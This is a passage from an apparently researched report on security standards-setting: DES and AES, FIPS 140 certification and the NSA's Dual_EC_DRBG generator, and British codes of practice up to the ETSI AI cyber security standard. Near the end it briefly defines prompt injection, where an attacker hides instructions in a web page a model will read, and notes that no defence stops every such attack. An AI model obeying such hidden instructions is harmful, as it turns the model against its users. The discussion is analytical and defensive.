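The machine makes it possible to check the earlier estimates. Diffie and Hellman's estimate of $5,000 per key implies that their machine would find 4,000 keys over a lifetime of 40,000 hours. The table assumes the same lifetime for the other machines and ignores running costs.

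| Machine | Price | Average time per key | Cost per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours | $5,000 |
| The workshop's estimate for 1990 | $72 million | 10 hours | $18,000 |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $90 |
| The EFF's machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 4.6 days | Under $700 |

Diffie and Hellman expected the cost to fall to $50 by about 1986, but it was still higher in 1993. The workshop's engineers were much further off, since Wiener's design was about 200 times cheaper per key than they had forecast for three years earlier. The EFF's machine was less efficient than Wiener's design, but the EFF had built it, so officials could no longer dismiss the attack as theoretical.

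These are only the public machines. An intelligence agency could have secretly built one years earlier, so nobody can say how much harm DES did by staying in use. Withdrawing a cipher also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Somebody who stored a bank's encrypted messages in 1985 could have read them in 1998. NIST compared the cipher's expected life with that of the equipment, but some of the data had to stay secret for longer.

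In October 1999 NIST approved new rules under which agencies could use ordinary DES only in existing systems. When they bought equipment for those systems, they were to choose Triple DES products where feasible and run them in ordinary DES mode. Triple DES products can run in this mode because Triple DES encrypts with one key, decrypts with a second and encrypts with a third. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES. An agency could therefore replace its machines one at a time and switch to Triple DES when the last one was ready.

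Triple DES is slower than DES, but it shows that NIST could have strengthened the standard without making users abandon everything at once. Diffie had suggested at the first 1976 workshop that the standard provide for multiple encryption.

### How NIST chose the replacement

NIST announced in January 1997 that it would look for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and issued a formal call for candidates that September. People from any country could enter. Candidates had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and their designers had to let anyone in the world use the winning cipher for free.

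NIST accepted 15 candidates in August 1998, from teams in about a dozen countries. Over the next two years, cryptographers tried to break the ciphers and published the results. Many had entered their own, which gave them a strong reason to find faults in the others. NIST held conferences in California, Rome and New York, and cut the list to five in August 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons. The government approved the standard in November 2001.

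The AES competition was open to international scrutiny, but other governments had no share in the decision. NIST wrote the requirements, set the schedule and picked the winner, so it never had to negotiate a compromise between several national ciphers. Foreign experts could influence the result only by designing a better cipher or finding a flaw, but they could check the evidence themselves. With DES, IBM had kept some of its design reasons secret at the NSA's request, which left critics suspecting a hidden weakness that nobody could rule out.

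The open process probably also made AES easier for other countries to accept. ISO's members voted in 1986 to approve DES as an international standard, but ISO then decided not to standardise ciphers at all and never published the standard. It later changed this policy and included AES in a standard in 2005.

NIST proposed withdrawing DES in July 2004. The Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005) records 15 responses. Seven supported withdrawal, and five did not oppose it but raised practical concerns, such as how to manage the transition. The other three objected because they and others had invested heavily in DES. NIST withdrew the standard on 19 May 2005 but kept the text online, marked as inadequate for federal data, so that private companies could still use it.

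Choosing AES took almost five years, about as long as the interval between reviews. NIST therefore had to start looking for a replacement at least one review before it expected to need one. If it had held the competition after the 1988 review, a new cipher might have been ready by the time Wiener published his design. The NSA might have resisted, since it was promoting its own secret ciphers, but NIST would at least have had something to offer users who said there was no alternative.

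### Where the comparison with AI stops

AES's key length also needs less frequent review. The EFF's machine would take about 60 billion billion years to search half the possible keys at AES's shortest key length. Computers would have to become enormously faster before such a search was practical. A standards body can safely freeze a requirement for a long time if it can build in a margin this large, and for a cipher the margin places little burden on users.

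No such calculation is possible for most AI safety criteria. Suppose evaluators spend a week trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack and fail. They cannot work out how long a better-funded team would need, and they have no setting like key length that would reliably double the work. In 1976, estimates of the cost of a machine that could find a DES key in about a day ranged from $20 million to $200 million, but they all measured the same thing, and the EFF could later test them by building a machine.

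But key length was only one part of DES's security. Nobody could calculate whether the cipher had a flaw that would let an attacker avoid trying all the keys. IBM told the second workshop that it had spent 17 person-years on analysis without finding one. That evidence is closer to what AI evaluators have, because its strength depends on how hard and how skilfully people have looked. The AES competition improved such evidence by giving rival experts a reason to attack each design and everything they needed to do it. An AI institute could invite similar scrutiny of its tests, but outside researchers would also need enough access to the models to repeat them.

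## FIPS 140 and the flawed generator Dual_EC_DRBG

A strong cipher such as AES gives no protection if the product running it leaks the key or picks one that an attacker can predict. The United States and Canada test cryptographic products against FIPS 140, a set of criteria that the US government first published in 1994. NIST has replaced the text twice, the second time with an ISO/IEC standard that was itself based on FIPS 140. From 2006 the scheme also certified products containing Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA whose output the agency may have been able to predict.

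### What a certificate covers

FIPS 140 applies to a "cryptographic module", the part of a product that encrypts data and handles keys. A module can be a chip, a complete device or a software library that many programs share. The vendor hires an accredited independent laboratory to test it. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. They have certified more than 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

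Each certificate gives one of four levels:

- Level 1: the module uses approved algorithms, implements them correctly, can erase its keys and tests itself when it starts
- Level 2: seals or coatings show whether somebody has opened the module
- Level 3: the module detects attempts to open it and erases its keys
- Level 4: the module also protects its keys against abnormal voltages and temperatures

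A software library for the Go programming language has a level 1 certificate that runs until November 2031, but the certificate applies only when a program uses the library in its approved mode. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that a certificate covers one exact version of a module and nothing in the product around it. NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that the criteria also leave out the supplier's reliability and ownership.

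Federal agencies nevertheless have to use certified modules when they encrypt sensitive data. NIST treats data encrypted with an uncertified module as if it were plain text. This is a reasonable rule for purchasing, and even 808bits, a critic of the scheme, credits it with driving worthless products off the market. The rule causes trouble when a certified module turns out to have a fault, because the repaired version has no certificate.

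### Replacing FIPS 140-2

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1994 | FIPS 140-1 |
| 2001 | FIPS 140-2 |
| 2005 | Discussion of a successor begins |
| 2006 | ISO/IEC 19790, which took FIPS 140-2 as its basis |
| 2007 and 2009 | NIST publishes drafts of a new US text, which it later drops |
| 2012 | Second edition of ISO/IEC 19790 |
| August 2015 | NIST asks whether agencies should use the ISO/IEC text |
| March 2019 | FIPS 140-3, which adopts the 2012 ISO/IEC text |
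| September 2020 | Laboratories can submit modules under FIPS 140-3 |
| April 2022 | NIST stops accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 |
| September 2026 | The last FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a "historical" list |

FIPS 140-3 took 14 years, counting from the first discussions mentioned in Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 Signed...Now What?* (2019). NIST has explained only part of the delay. Its project history, *FIPS 140-3 Development*, begins with the 2015 request, which drew comments from 17 organisations, and gives no reason for abandoning the earlier drafts.

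Most of the visible work on FIPS 140-3 after 2015 was administrative. Technical disagreement probably does not explain how long it took, because the new requirements differ little from the old ones. The main addition concerns attacks that do not require opening the module, such as measuring its power use during encryption. FIPS 140-3 refers laboratories to two ISO/IEC texts, one for the requirements and one for the tests. After approval, NIST needed another 18 months to write seven documents adapting these texts to the US and Canadian scheme, revise its manuals and update the examination for testers.

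The seven documents let NIST drop a weak cipher even if ISO takes years to revise the general requirements. The ISO/IEC text sets those requirements, while NIST keeps its own list of approved algorithms and can change it without asking other countries. But the general requirements were seven years old when the United States adopted them, and 14 years old when the last FIPS 140-2 certificates expired.

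### The queue for certificates

NIST announced a "significant backlog" in September 2020, the month it began accepting modules under the new criteria. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* attributed the backlog to limited resources, because the people reviewing modules were also needed to prepare the change.

The backlog lasted for years. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security module shows that the module waited 329 days for its review to begin, and the review took 48 days. For an Intel module, sec-certs recorded 250 days of waiting and 91 days of review. These are only two cases, but in both the wait was much longer than the review.

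FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 614 vendors with FIPS 140-3 certificates in July 2026, two months before the old certificates expired. It also counted 285 modules under review and 234 still in laboratories. A cloud provider whose new module was still waiting for a certificate could keep using the old module or switch to the new one early. FedRAMP told providers to record either choice as an open vulnerability and said it would not help them decide.

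The "historical" list softened the deadline. Agencies should not put modules from that list into new systems, but they may keep using them in existing ones after judging the risk. NIST did not have to find that the old modules had become unsafe, and nobody had to switch them off on the day of the deadline.

Reviewers also seem to have sped up. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules on 30 November 2026, all under FIPS 140-3. Of the 172 it named, only 13 were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had reached that stage in the previous five weeks. Another 52 were waiting for their laboratories to answer reviewers' comments. NIST is also trying to automate part of the process, although atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) reported that NIST had only just finalised a status report dated September 2024.

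Customers who need certified modules still get new protections late. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, released a version with algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. That version was certified 19 months later, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). In December 2026, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records Hurst examined covered either of the two main algorithms of this kind, although browsers were already using one. Even after a library is certified, customers may have to wait for each product's manufacturer to build it in.

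### How the NSA's generator became a standard

A module needs random numbers to make its keys. It usually collects a little true randomness from the hardware and uses a generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

In June 2006 NIST approved four random number generators in SP 800-90. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) explains that three of them used standard components such as ciphers. The fourth, Dual_EC_DRBG, relied on a pair of published constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict the generator's output after seeing a little of it. Outsiders could not tell from the constants whether anyone had kept such a number.

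Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, traced how the generator got into the standard. It came from the NSA, but NIST did not disclose this in any document it published at the time. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the two NIST editors, asked where one of the constants had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that the constant could be produced another way, which would have made a back door much harder to build. The NSA had rejected the idea, and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that the significance had not been clear at the time.

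Others had noticed the danger before NIST approved the text. Two cryptographers at Certicom found it by January 2005 but apparently did not tell the US committee drafting a matching standard. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to that committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices that used them to be able to pass FIPS 140.

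NIST responded by adding an appendix on generating alternative constants, but recommended that nobody use it. The FIPS 140 certification rules went further and barred any module with different constants, so vendors who wanted certification could not take the simplest precaution, which was to generate their own.

The generator had public critics too. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and academic papers in March and May 2006 showed that its output was not random enough. NIST was still editing the text in May, but it approved the generator in June without fixing the problem. It already had three better generators, so most users would have lost nothing if it had left this one out.

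### From the warning to the withdrawal

In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, publicly warned that the generator could contain a back door. NIST kept the generator, saying it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret number. This was the wrong test, because outsiders could show that such a number might exist, but probably only a leak or a confession would show that somebody had it. NIST could have published new constants and explained how it had produced them without deciding whether the NSA was guilty.

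Dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator, although most cryptographers thought by the end of 2007 that it had been abandoned. It was the default in BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

On 5 September 2013, newspapers reported on classified documents that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST had kept the generator for six years after the 2007 warning. Within days of the news reports, it advised against using the generator and reopened the text for comment, although the mathematics had not changed. NIST (2014) removed the generator from a new draft on 21 April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It told vendors to switch without waiting for the final version, which it issued in 2015.

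Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and that others were free to use their own constants. Bernstein and colleagues found no public comment from the NSA on why certification forbade other constants, or on the payment to RSA. Nobody outside the agency has proved that it kept the secret number, but George's account does not explain the most suspicious facts.

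### Repairing OpenSSL's certified module

FIPS 140 never required Dual_EC_DRBG, since any of the four generators would do, as DavidJohnston (2014) pointed out in a comment on *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw*. OpenSSL's developers knew of its poor reputation but included it because a sponsor had asked for everything in NIST's publication. Steve Marquess, who managed the work, explained in a December 2013 notice from OpenSSL that certification took about a year on average and that the project had to wait years between attempts, so it tried to fit as much as possible into each one. The developers also asked their laboratory whether they could choose their own constants, but it refused.

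The notice announced that a fault in the certified module made the generator fail whenever a program tried to use it. The module had passed the generator's official tests several hundred times. Those tests ran in a special mode, and the fault appeared only in normal use.

Correcting the fault required changing one line of code. But any change to the module, even to remove a severe vulnerability, left it uncertified until a laboratory had retested it and the government had reviewed it. OpenSSL decided not to correct the fault and began removing the generator. By luck, the fault had protected customers, and it showed that nobody had been using the suspect generator through this module.

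In late 2007, the developers had found a more dangerous security flaw in another generator in their certified module. To pass certification, they had added code that made the generator predictable during tests. Duchovni (2007) explained in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* that the tests covered only this predictable mode, so it was easy to miss that the generator was not taking in fresh randomness in normal use. According to 808bits, the FIPS self-tests also caused a later flaw in a certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in.

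The developers could not release an ordinary patch for the 2007 flaw. In a message that Metzger (2007) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, Marquess explained that the certifiers also wanted them to correct a second, harmless bug in a required self-test, inside code that needed a longer approval. Marquess thought the whole process might take as little as a couple of weeks. Meanwhile, the certifiers declared the generator non-compliant, which in practice revoked the module's certificate and left customers who had to use certified encryption without a certified version of the module, old or repaired.

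The certifiers had good reason to control changes, because a certificate means little if the vendor can freely alter the module after the tests, and a hurried repair can introduce new faults. They could still have given security repairs a provisional certificate for, say, 90 days while a laboratory checked them. Customers would have run some risk from an untested repair, but less than from a flaw that attackers already knew about.

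The cost of certification also influenced what went into the module. OpenSSL would have had less reason to include a generator it distrusted if it could have added one later at little expense. Slow revision can make products worse even before anyone finds a fault. An institute that certified AI models version by version would face the same problem, because a developer might delay a safety fix to keep its certificate.

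### NIST's review of its own process

In May 2014 NIST's main outside advisory committee asked a group of experts to examine how NIST wrote cryptographic standards. Each expert reported separately, and the committee published its recommendations that July in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). In its own summary, NIST accepted that procedural weaknesses had led it to include the generator despite known concerns. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that this happened mainly because NIST had too few experts in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

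The documents that Bernstein and colleagues collected support this finding. In notes on an early draft, Kelsey admitted he had reached "the limit of my competence" on the mathematics behind Dual_EC_DRBG. He asked for help from others, including "one of the NSA guys", so NIST was relying on the generator's designers to check their own work.

The reviewers wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more closely with universities and companies. A 2002 law requires NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA when it writes security standards, so NIST needed enough expertise of its own to disagree with them.

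NIST (2015) reported back to the committee in February 2015. It had published draft procedures a year earlier, and it held a second round of public comment before finalising them in March 2016. NIST says the final procedures incorporate the committee's recommendations. They cover how NIST develops standards, while the certification scheme sets the rules for repairing certified modules. A better development process might have kept Dual_EC_DRBG out of the standard, but it would not have helped OpenSSL get a corrected module to its customers.

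### Why international adoption did not catch the flaw

ISO published Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST did. By the summer of 2003, an ISO/IEC subcommittee had spent years drafting a standard for random number generators that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement from its own unfinished work, which contained the NSA's generator and constants. ISO included the generator in ISO/IEC 18031:2005, and NIST published its version in June 2006.

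According to the *New York Times*, the NSA wrote the standard, pushed it hard on the international group and privately described the effort as "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues call the result a takeover. Judging by the vote, most countries had been satisfied with a text that left the generator out. They probably accepted the American replacement because it was more detailed and came from a country with a lot of expertise, much as NIST had accepted the generator from the NSA.

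When the subcommittee revised the standard in 2011, four years after the public warning, it kept the generator, with the suspect constants as defaults. After the disclosures of 2013, it issued *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011*, which pointed readers to NIST's advice. The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists a correction to the standard in 2014, an amendment in 2017 and a new edition in 2025. So the international body followed NIST in responding to the problem, though it had published the generator first.

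Public access to the text mattered more than the number of countries involved. NIST's text was free online, while the ISO standard and the matching American one cost enough to discourage outside scrutiny. Kelsey later called the public review of the American standard "not very public". The cryptographers who criticised the generator in 2006 and 2007 worked at universities and at Microsoft, and nobody had asked them to approve it.

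An international vote adds assurance only if some voters have checked the text independently. Unlike the rival designers in the AES competition, no one on the ISO subcommittee had a strong reason to attack the American generator. Before the vote, ISO's members could have asked a team from countries not involved in its design to try to break it and to explain where every constant came from.

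## British codes of practice that became international standards

The United States got the NSA's generator into an ISO standard partly by bringing a more detailed text than the committee had. Britain has also brought ready-made texts to standards bodies, including three codes of practice, which are voluntary recommendations for organisations. These codes cover information security management, internet-connected consumer devices and the cyber security of AI.

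| | Information security | Connected devices | AI cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|
| British text | BS 7799, February 1995 | Code of practice, October 2018 | Code of practice, January 2025 |
| Next step | Revised edition, 1999 | ETSI TS 103 645, February 2019 | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 |
| Wider standard | ISO/IEC 17799, December 2000 | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| Total time | Almost 6 years | 20 months | 10 months |

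ETSI is one of three standards organisations that the EU recognises, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Its own members can approve a technical specification (TS), but a European Standard (EN) needs a vote by national standards bodies.

### BS 7799 and its first defeat

By December 1993, the British Standards Institution (BSI) had published a code on managing information security. That month, a member of parliament asked whether the trade ministry wrote the code into contracts with computer suppliers. The ministry welcomed the code as a practical guide but based its tender requirements on central government's own standards (Hansard, 1993). The code became a British Standard on 15 February 1995 as BSI's *Information security management* (1995), usually called BS 7799.

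BS 7799 listed measures, called "controls", that an organisation could choose from, such as virus detection, plans for keeping the business running after a disaster, and rules on copying software. It covered how an organisation runs the systems it has installed, whereas the Common Criteria cover the security features of a product.

Britain offered BS 7799 to ISO in the summer of 1996 and narrowly lost the vote. Several countries that had voted for it used it anyway. Australia and New Zealand replaced the references to British law with references to their own and published the result as AS/NZS 4444. The Netherlands adopted the whole text and opened a certification scheme in early 1997, before Britain had one.

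The original code was a list of suggestions, so assessors could not use it to certify companies. Some suggestions would not apply to a given company, and the company might need measures that were not on the list. BSI therefore wrote a second part, which set out the process a company must follow to identify its risks, choose controls and check that they work. The original code, revised in 1999, became Part 1.

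### The fast-track vote of 2000

In October 1999 Britain submitted Part 1 to ISO again, this time by the "fast track", which lets an existing text skip the drafting stages and go straight to a vote. The ballot closed in August 2000 with enough votes in favour. ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international information security standard* (2000) reported that a meeting in Tokyo would then consider the comments. The editors made only eight minor changes, and the text came out as ISO/IEC 17799 on 1 December 2000.

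According to Michael Rasmussen, a Forrester Research analyst quoted in ESJ's *Evaluating the New ISO 17799 Standard* (2005), every G7 country except Britain voted against ISO 17799, but it passed because it was popular among smaller countries. They could outvote the six opponents because each country has one vote. According to Quality Digest, a fast-track ballot that ended in 2008 needed ISO's usual two-thirds in favour, with no more than a quarter against. If the same rules applied in 2000, the standard could have passed with 18 votes in favour and six against.

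Rasmussen listed several objections:

- disputes about wording
- a focus on large, centralised organisations
- too little guidance on analysing and managing risk
- conflicts with some countries' laws, including privacy laws

The opponents tried once more to stop publication in November 2000, when the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology met in Tromsø, Norway. The meeting's resolutions, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2000), include a motion to suspend publication until inconsistencies were resolved between the British text and TR 13335, an existing ISO/IEC report on the same subject. The committee had published TR 13335 as a guideline because national requirements varied.

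| Position on suspending publication | Countries |
|---|---|
| For (7) | Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, United States |
| Against (8) | Australia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Abstained (4) | China, New Zealand, Portugal, Switzerland |

This record supports most of Rasmussen's account. Five of the six G7 countries said to have opposed the standard wanted to suspend it, and the sixth, Italy, is not on the list. Australia and the Netherlands, which already used the British text, voted to go ahead, although New Zealand abstained.

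Delegates at the same meeting then agreed unanimously that inconsistent standards would confuse users and damage the committee's reputation. They reminded the office that handles fast-track proposals to check them for obvious contradictions with existing standards. Even countries that wanted ISO/IEC 17799 published therefore accepted that the check mattered.

Publishing the text as a technical report would have been less contentious. Alicia Clay of NIST, who sat on the committee that edited the standard, told CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* that many national bodies would have been "very agreeable" to this. Clay said ISO/IEC 17799 read like a report, but reports carry less weight and people do not usually talk about conforming to them. Britain presumably wanted a standard for that extra weight.

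The revision showed that the objectors were right about the text. But their motion set no deadline for resolving the inconsistencies, and the revision took almost five years. A technical report with a fixed review date would have given users guidance sooner, without requiring ISO to endorse a text that most of the largest economies had rejected.

### What the 2005 edition corrected

ISO/IEC began revising the standard soon after publishing it. The United States strongly favoured the revision, according to NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002). One of the two editors came from the UK and the other from Germany, which had tried to stop the first edition. CIO described the general American attitude as resignation. Clay said the United States was working on the revision partly so that American businesses could live with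 the standard if it caught on.

NIST found that the 2000 edition covered ten topics but treated none in depth. It did not contain enough detail for a thorough security review or a certification scheme, and NIST recommended using more technical guidance alongside it.

The second edition came out in June 2005. ISO (2005) lists 11 topics, of which one, managing security incidents, was new. The revision also added or improved guidance on outsourcing, software patches, mobile devices and wireless networks. It addressed the complaint about risk by linking the standard to ISO 13335, the successor to the report that the standard had contradicted. It added little technical depth. Rasmussen said the new edition still gave organisations the scope of a security programme without the detail of a strong one.

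ISO renumbered the standard as ISO/IEC 27002 in July 2007 without changing its content (ISO, 2007). New editions followed in 2013 and 2022. Hicomply's *The History and Evolution of ISO 27001*, a page from a company that sells compliance software, says the 2022 update cut the list to 93 controls and added new ones for cloud services, threat intelligence and secure coding.

Businesses had been using cloud services for well over a decade by 2022. The delay did less harm than the Orange Book's missing network rules, because even the 2000 edition stated that organisations might need controls it did not list. A company that moved its files to the cloud in 2012 could add its own protections without waiting for ISO, but the list did not help it decide which ones to add.

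### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers

In 2002 ISO had no plans for an international version of Part 2, the part companies could be certified against. But organisations in at least nine countries and territories outside Britain were already using it, including some in Japan and South Korea, whose delegates had voted to suspend Part 1. According to BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, BSI submitted Part 2 to ISO. It became ISO/IEC 27001 in late 2005.

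The main difference between the two standards is that ISO/IEC 17799 gave recommendations, worded with "should", while ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements, worded with "shall", that an auditor can check. It mostly requires organisations to follow a process. For example, a company that wants a certificate for its payroll service must define which offices and systems the certificate will cover, list the risks, decide which ones to reduce, and choose controls. It must also explain why it left out any control on the standard's list. The auditor checks whether the company has done all this and follows its own decisions.

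Critics say that management standards certify paperwork, because a company that underestimates the risk of someone stealing its salary records can choose weak protection and still have a well-run process on paper. It can also leave its most vulnerable systems outside the scope, much as vendors could leave weak features out of a Common Criteria security target.

A good auditor can reduce the problem by looking at what people do. *ISO 17799*, an SC Media article by the consultants Jonathan Gossels and Richard Mackey, describes a review in which clients had to provide evidence for each security measure they claimed. If a client said its employees did not keep passwords on Post-it notes, the reviewers went to the offices and looked. The review often took two to five days. Gossels and Mackey defended the standard because it gave security staff, executives and business partners a common vocabulary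 and helped persuade managers that buying a firewall was not enough. But they thought formal certification made sense only in very unusual circumstances, partly because it would cost too much, and they recommended the cheaper reviews that their own company sold.

The number of certificates does not show whether the standard improves security. Companies that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with, so fewer breaches among them would not prove that the certificate helped. A useful study would have to compare similar companies before and after certification, which is difficult because many companies do not disclose their breaches. ISO presented the 2005 code more modestly, as a common basis for organisations' own security rules and a way to build confidence between them. A shared vocabulary and list of topics can plausibly do that even if the effect on breaches is unknown.

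### The 2018 code for connected devices

The code for consumer devices started from the much narrower problem of default passwords. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, mainly by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. Many owners had never changed the password, and on some devices they couldn't.

The British government published its code of practice in October 2018, with 13 guidelines for makers of products such as baby monitors and smart speakers. It put three first because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term:

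1. Do not use default passwords.
2. Give security researchers a way to report vulnerabilities.
3. Keep software updated.

ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard kept the 13 headings, added a section on data protection and divided the guidelines into detailed provisions, some mandatory and some recommended. For example, the original password rule allowed a manufacturer to give each camera a different password that an attacker could work out from its serial number. EN 303 645 also requires manufacturers to generate passwords in a way that resists automated attacks on a whole product line.

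The ban on shared default passwords was a suitable rule to freeze early. It applies to almost any device that has a password, costs little, and blocks an attack that criminals were already using. A tester can check it by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing their passwords. It is equally easy to check whether a manufacturer publishes a contact for vulnerability reports. The password rule is also unlikely to become harmful as technology changes, because giving many devices the same password will remain unsafe.

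Requirements for updates were harder to settle because the right support period depends on the product and how long people keep it, and some very simple devices cannot accept updates at all. The standard therefore requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide updates but sets no universal minimum.

Many other provisions remained recommendations because what is appropriate depends on the product. For example, EN 303 645 recommends that devices keep working locally when they lose their network connection. This is important for a door lock but hardly applies to a speaker that only streams music.

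Several countries built labels or laws on this work:

- **Finland** introduced a voluntary security label in November 2019.
- **Singapore** introduced one with four levels in October 2020. The lowest level covers basics such as passwords and updates, and the highest includes attempts by a laboratory to break in.
- **Germany** later based its label for consumer devices on EN 303 645. Singapore recognises both the German and Finnish labels.
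- **The United Kingdom** made three requirements mandatory in April 2024, covering passwords, vulnerability reports and a published support period.
- **Australia** made requirements on the same three subjects mandatory in March 2026.

*A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says the British law built on the 2018 code. The government legislated because manufacturers were adopting the voluntary code too slowly. This weakens the idea that companies will adopt a good code without being required to, since even cheap and uncontroversial requirements needed a law. The law also froze less than the code, because it left ten of the 13 guidelines voluntary.

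The effect of the password rule is easier to establish than that of ISO/IEC 27001, because inspectors can count the new products that still break it. Fewer shared passwords should make attacks like Mirai harder, but that would not show that devices have become safer overall, since attackers can switch to software flaws and old devices stay in homes for years after the rules change.

### The AI cyber security code

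The British government's AI code developed from guidelines that its National Cyber Security Centre and an American agency published in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed those guidelines. In May 2024 DSIT published a draft code with 12 principles and said it planned to submit a revised version to ETSI that September. The draft covered attacks on AI systems but not the dangers that the systems themselves might pose, which DSIT's AI Security Institute studies.

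DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 replies. Of the 116 respondents who answered a question about the plan to publish a code and then turn it into a global standard, 80 percent agreed with the plan, 11 percent disagreed and 9 percent did not know. Some opponents thought the world did not need another standard. Others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. Some supporters worried about overlap with American and European work.

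Respondents were less happy with the level of detail. Only 45 percent thought the code had enough detail to improve the security of AI systems, while 32 percent thought it did not. DSIT called the 45 percent "a majority" and cited this support as one reason not to add more to the code. Its other, better reason was that it did not want the code to be prescriptive. It instead commissioned a separate implementation guide, which can be updated without revising the code.

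DSIT published the final code on 31 January 2025, about four months after it had planned to submit the code to ETSI. DSIT had added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and replaced the term "data controllers" because it already had a meaning in data protection law. ETSI issued the technical specification in April. National standards bodies considered the European Standard from 8 September to 8 December, when ETSI adopted it.

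ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out the 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security as well as performance; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility |
| Development | Identify and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate |
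| Deployment | Communicate with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Provide security updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

Some of the requirements are easy to check. Developers must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, as in the 2018 code. If they share parts of a model, they must also publish cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters that let a recipient confirm nobody has altered the files.

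The requirements on testing are much looser. Developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and those who deploy a system must test it first. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them. It does not specify which attacks to try, how long to keep trying or what result is good enough, so two companies could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

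Another provision requires more than anyone can currently deliver. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. These include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Nobody has a defence that stops every such attack, and the standard states elsewhere that extra risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply. An assessor would have to either fail every product or read the requirement less literally and decide how much resistance is enough. Laboratories faced the same difficulty with the British PIN terminals.

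ETSI also left some awkward British wording in place. The definition of "end-users" still mentions expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers, although the text is now a European Standard. "Affected entities" are defined as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which seems to contradict the name. DSIT had used almost the same words in January 2025. The definition matters a little because the standard recommends helping affected entities after a cyber incident. These errors are small, but they suggest that nobody edited the text very closely in the ten months it took to go from British code to European Standard.

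SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) said that the vote by national bodies had strengthened the standard's authority. Its formal effect is limited to Europe, where national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's adoption took effect on 31 December 2025, and ISS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) records Serbia's on 31 March 2026.

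Companies do not have to follow a standard just because a standards body has adopted it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. On that evidence, the standard is not harmonised, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with EU law. It is also too new for anyone to know whether companies that follow it suffer fewer attacks.

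### Why these codes spread

In all three cases Britain had a complete text when others only wanted one in general terms. But that was not enough, since ISO rejected BS 7799 in 1996. By the second vote BSI had revised it, and Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands had been using it for several years. Their experience probably reassured some voters and gave those countries a reason to want an international standard that matched their national versions.

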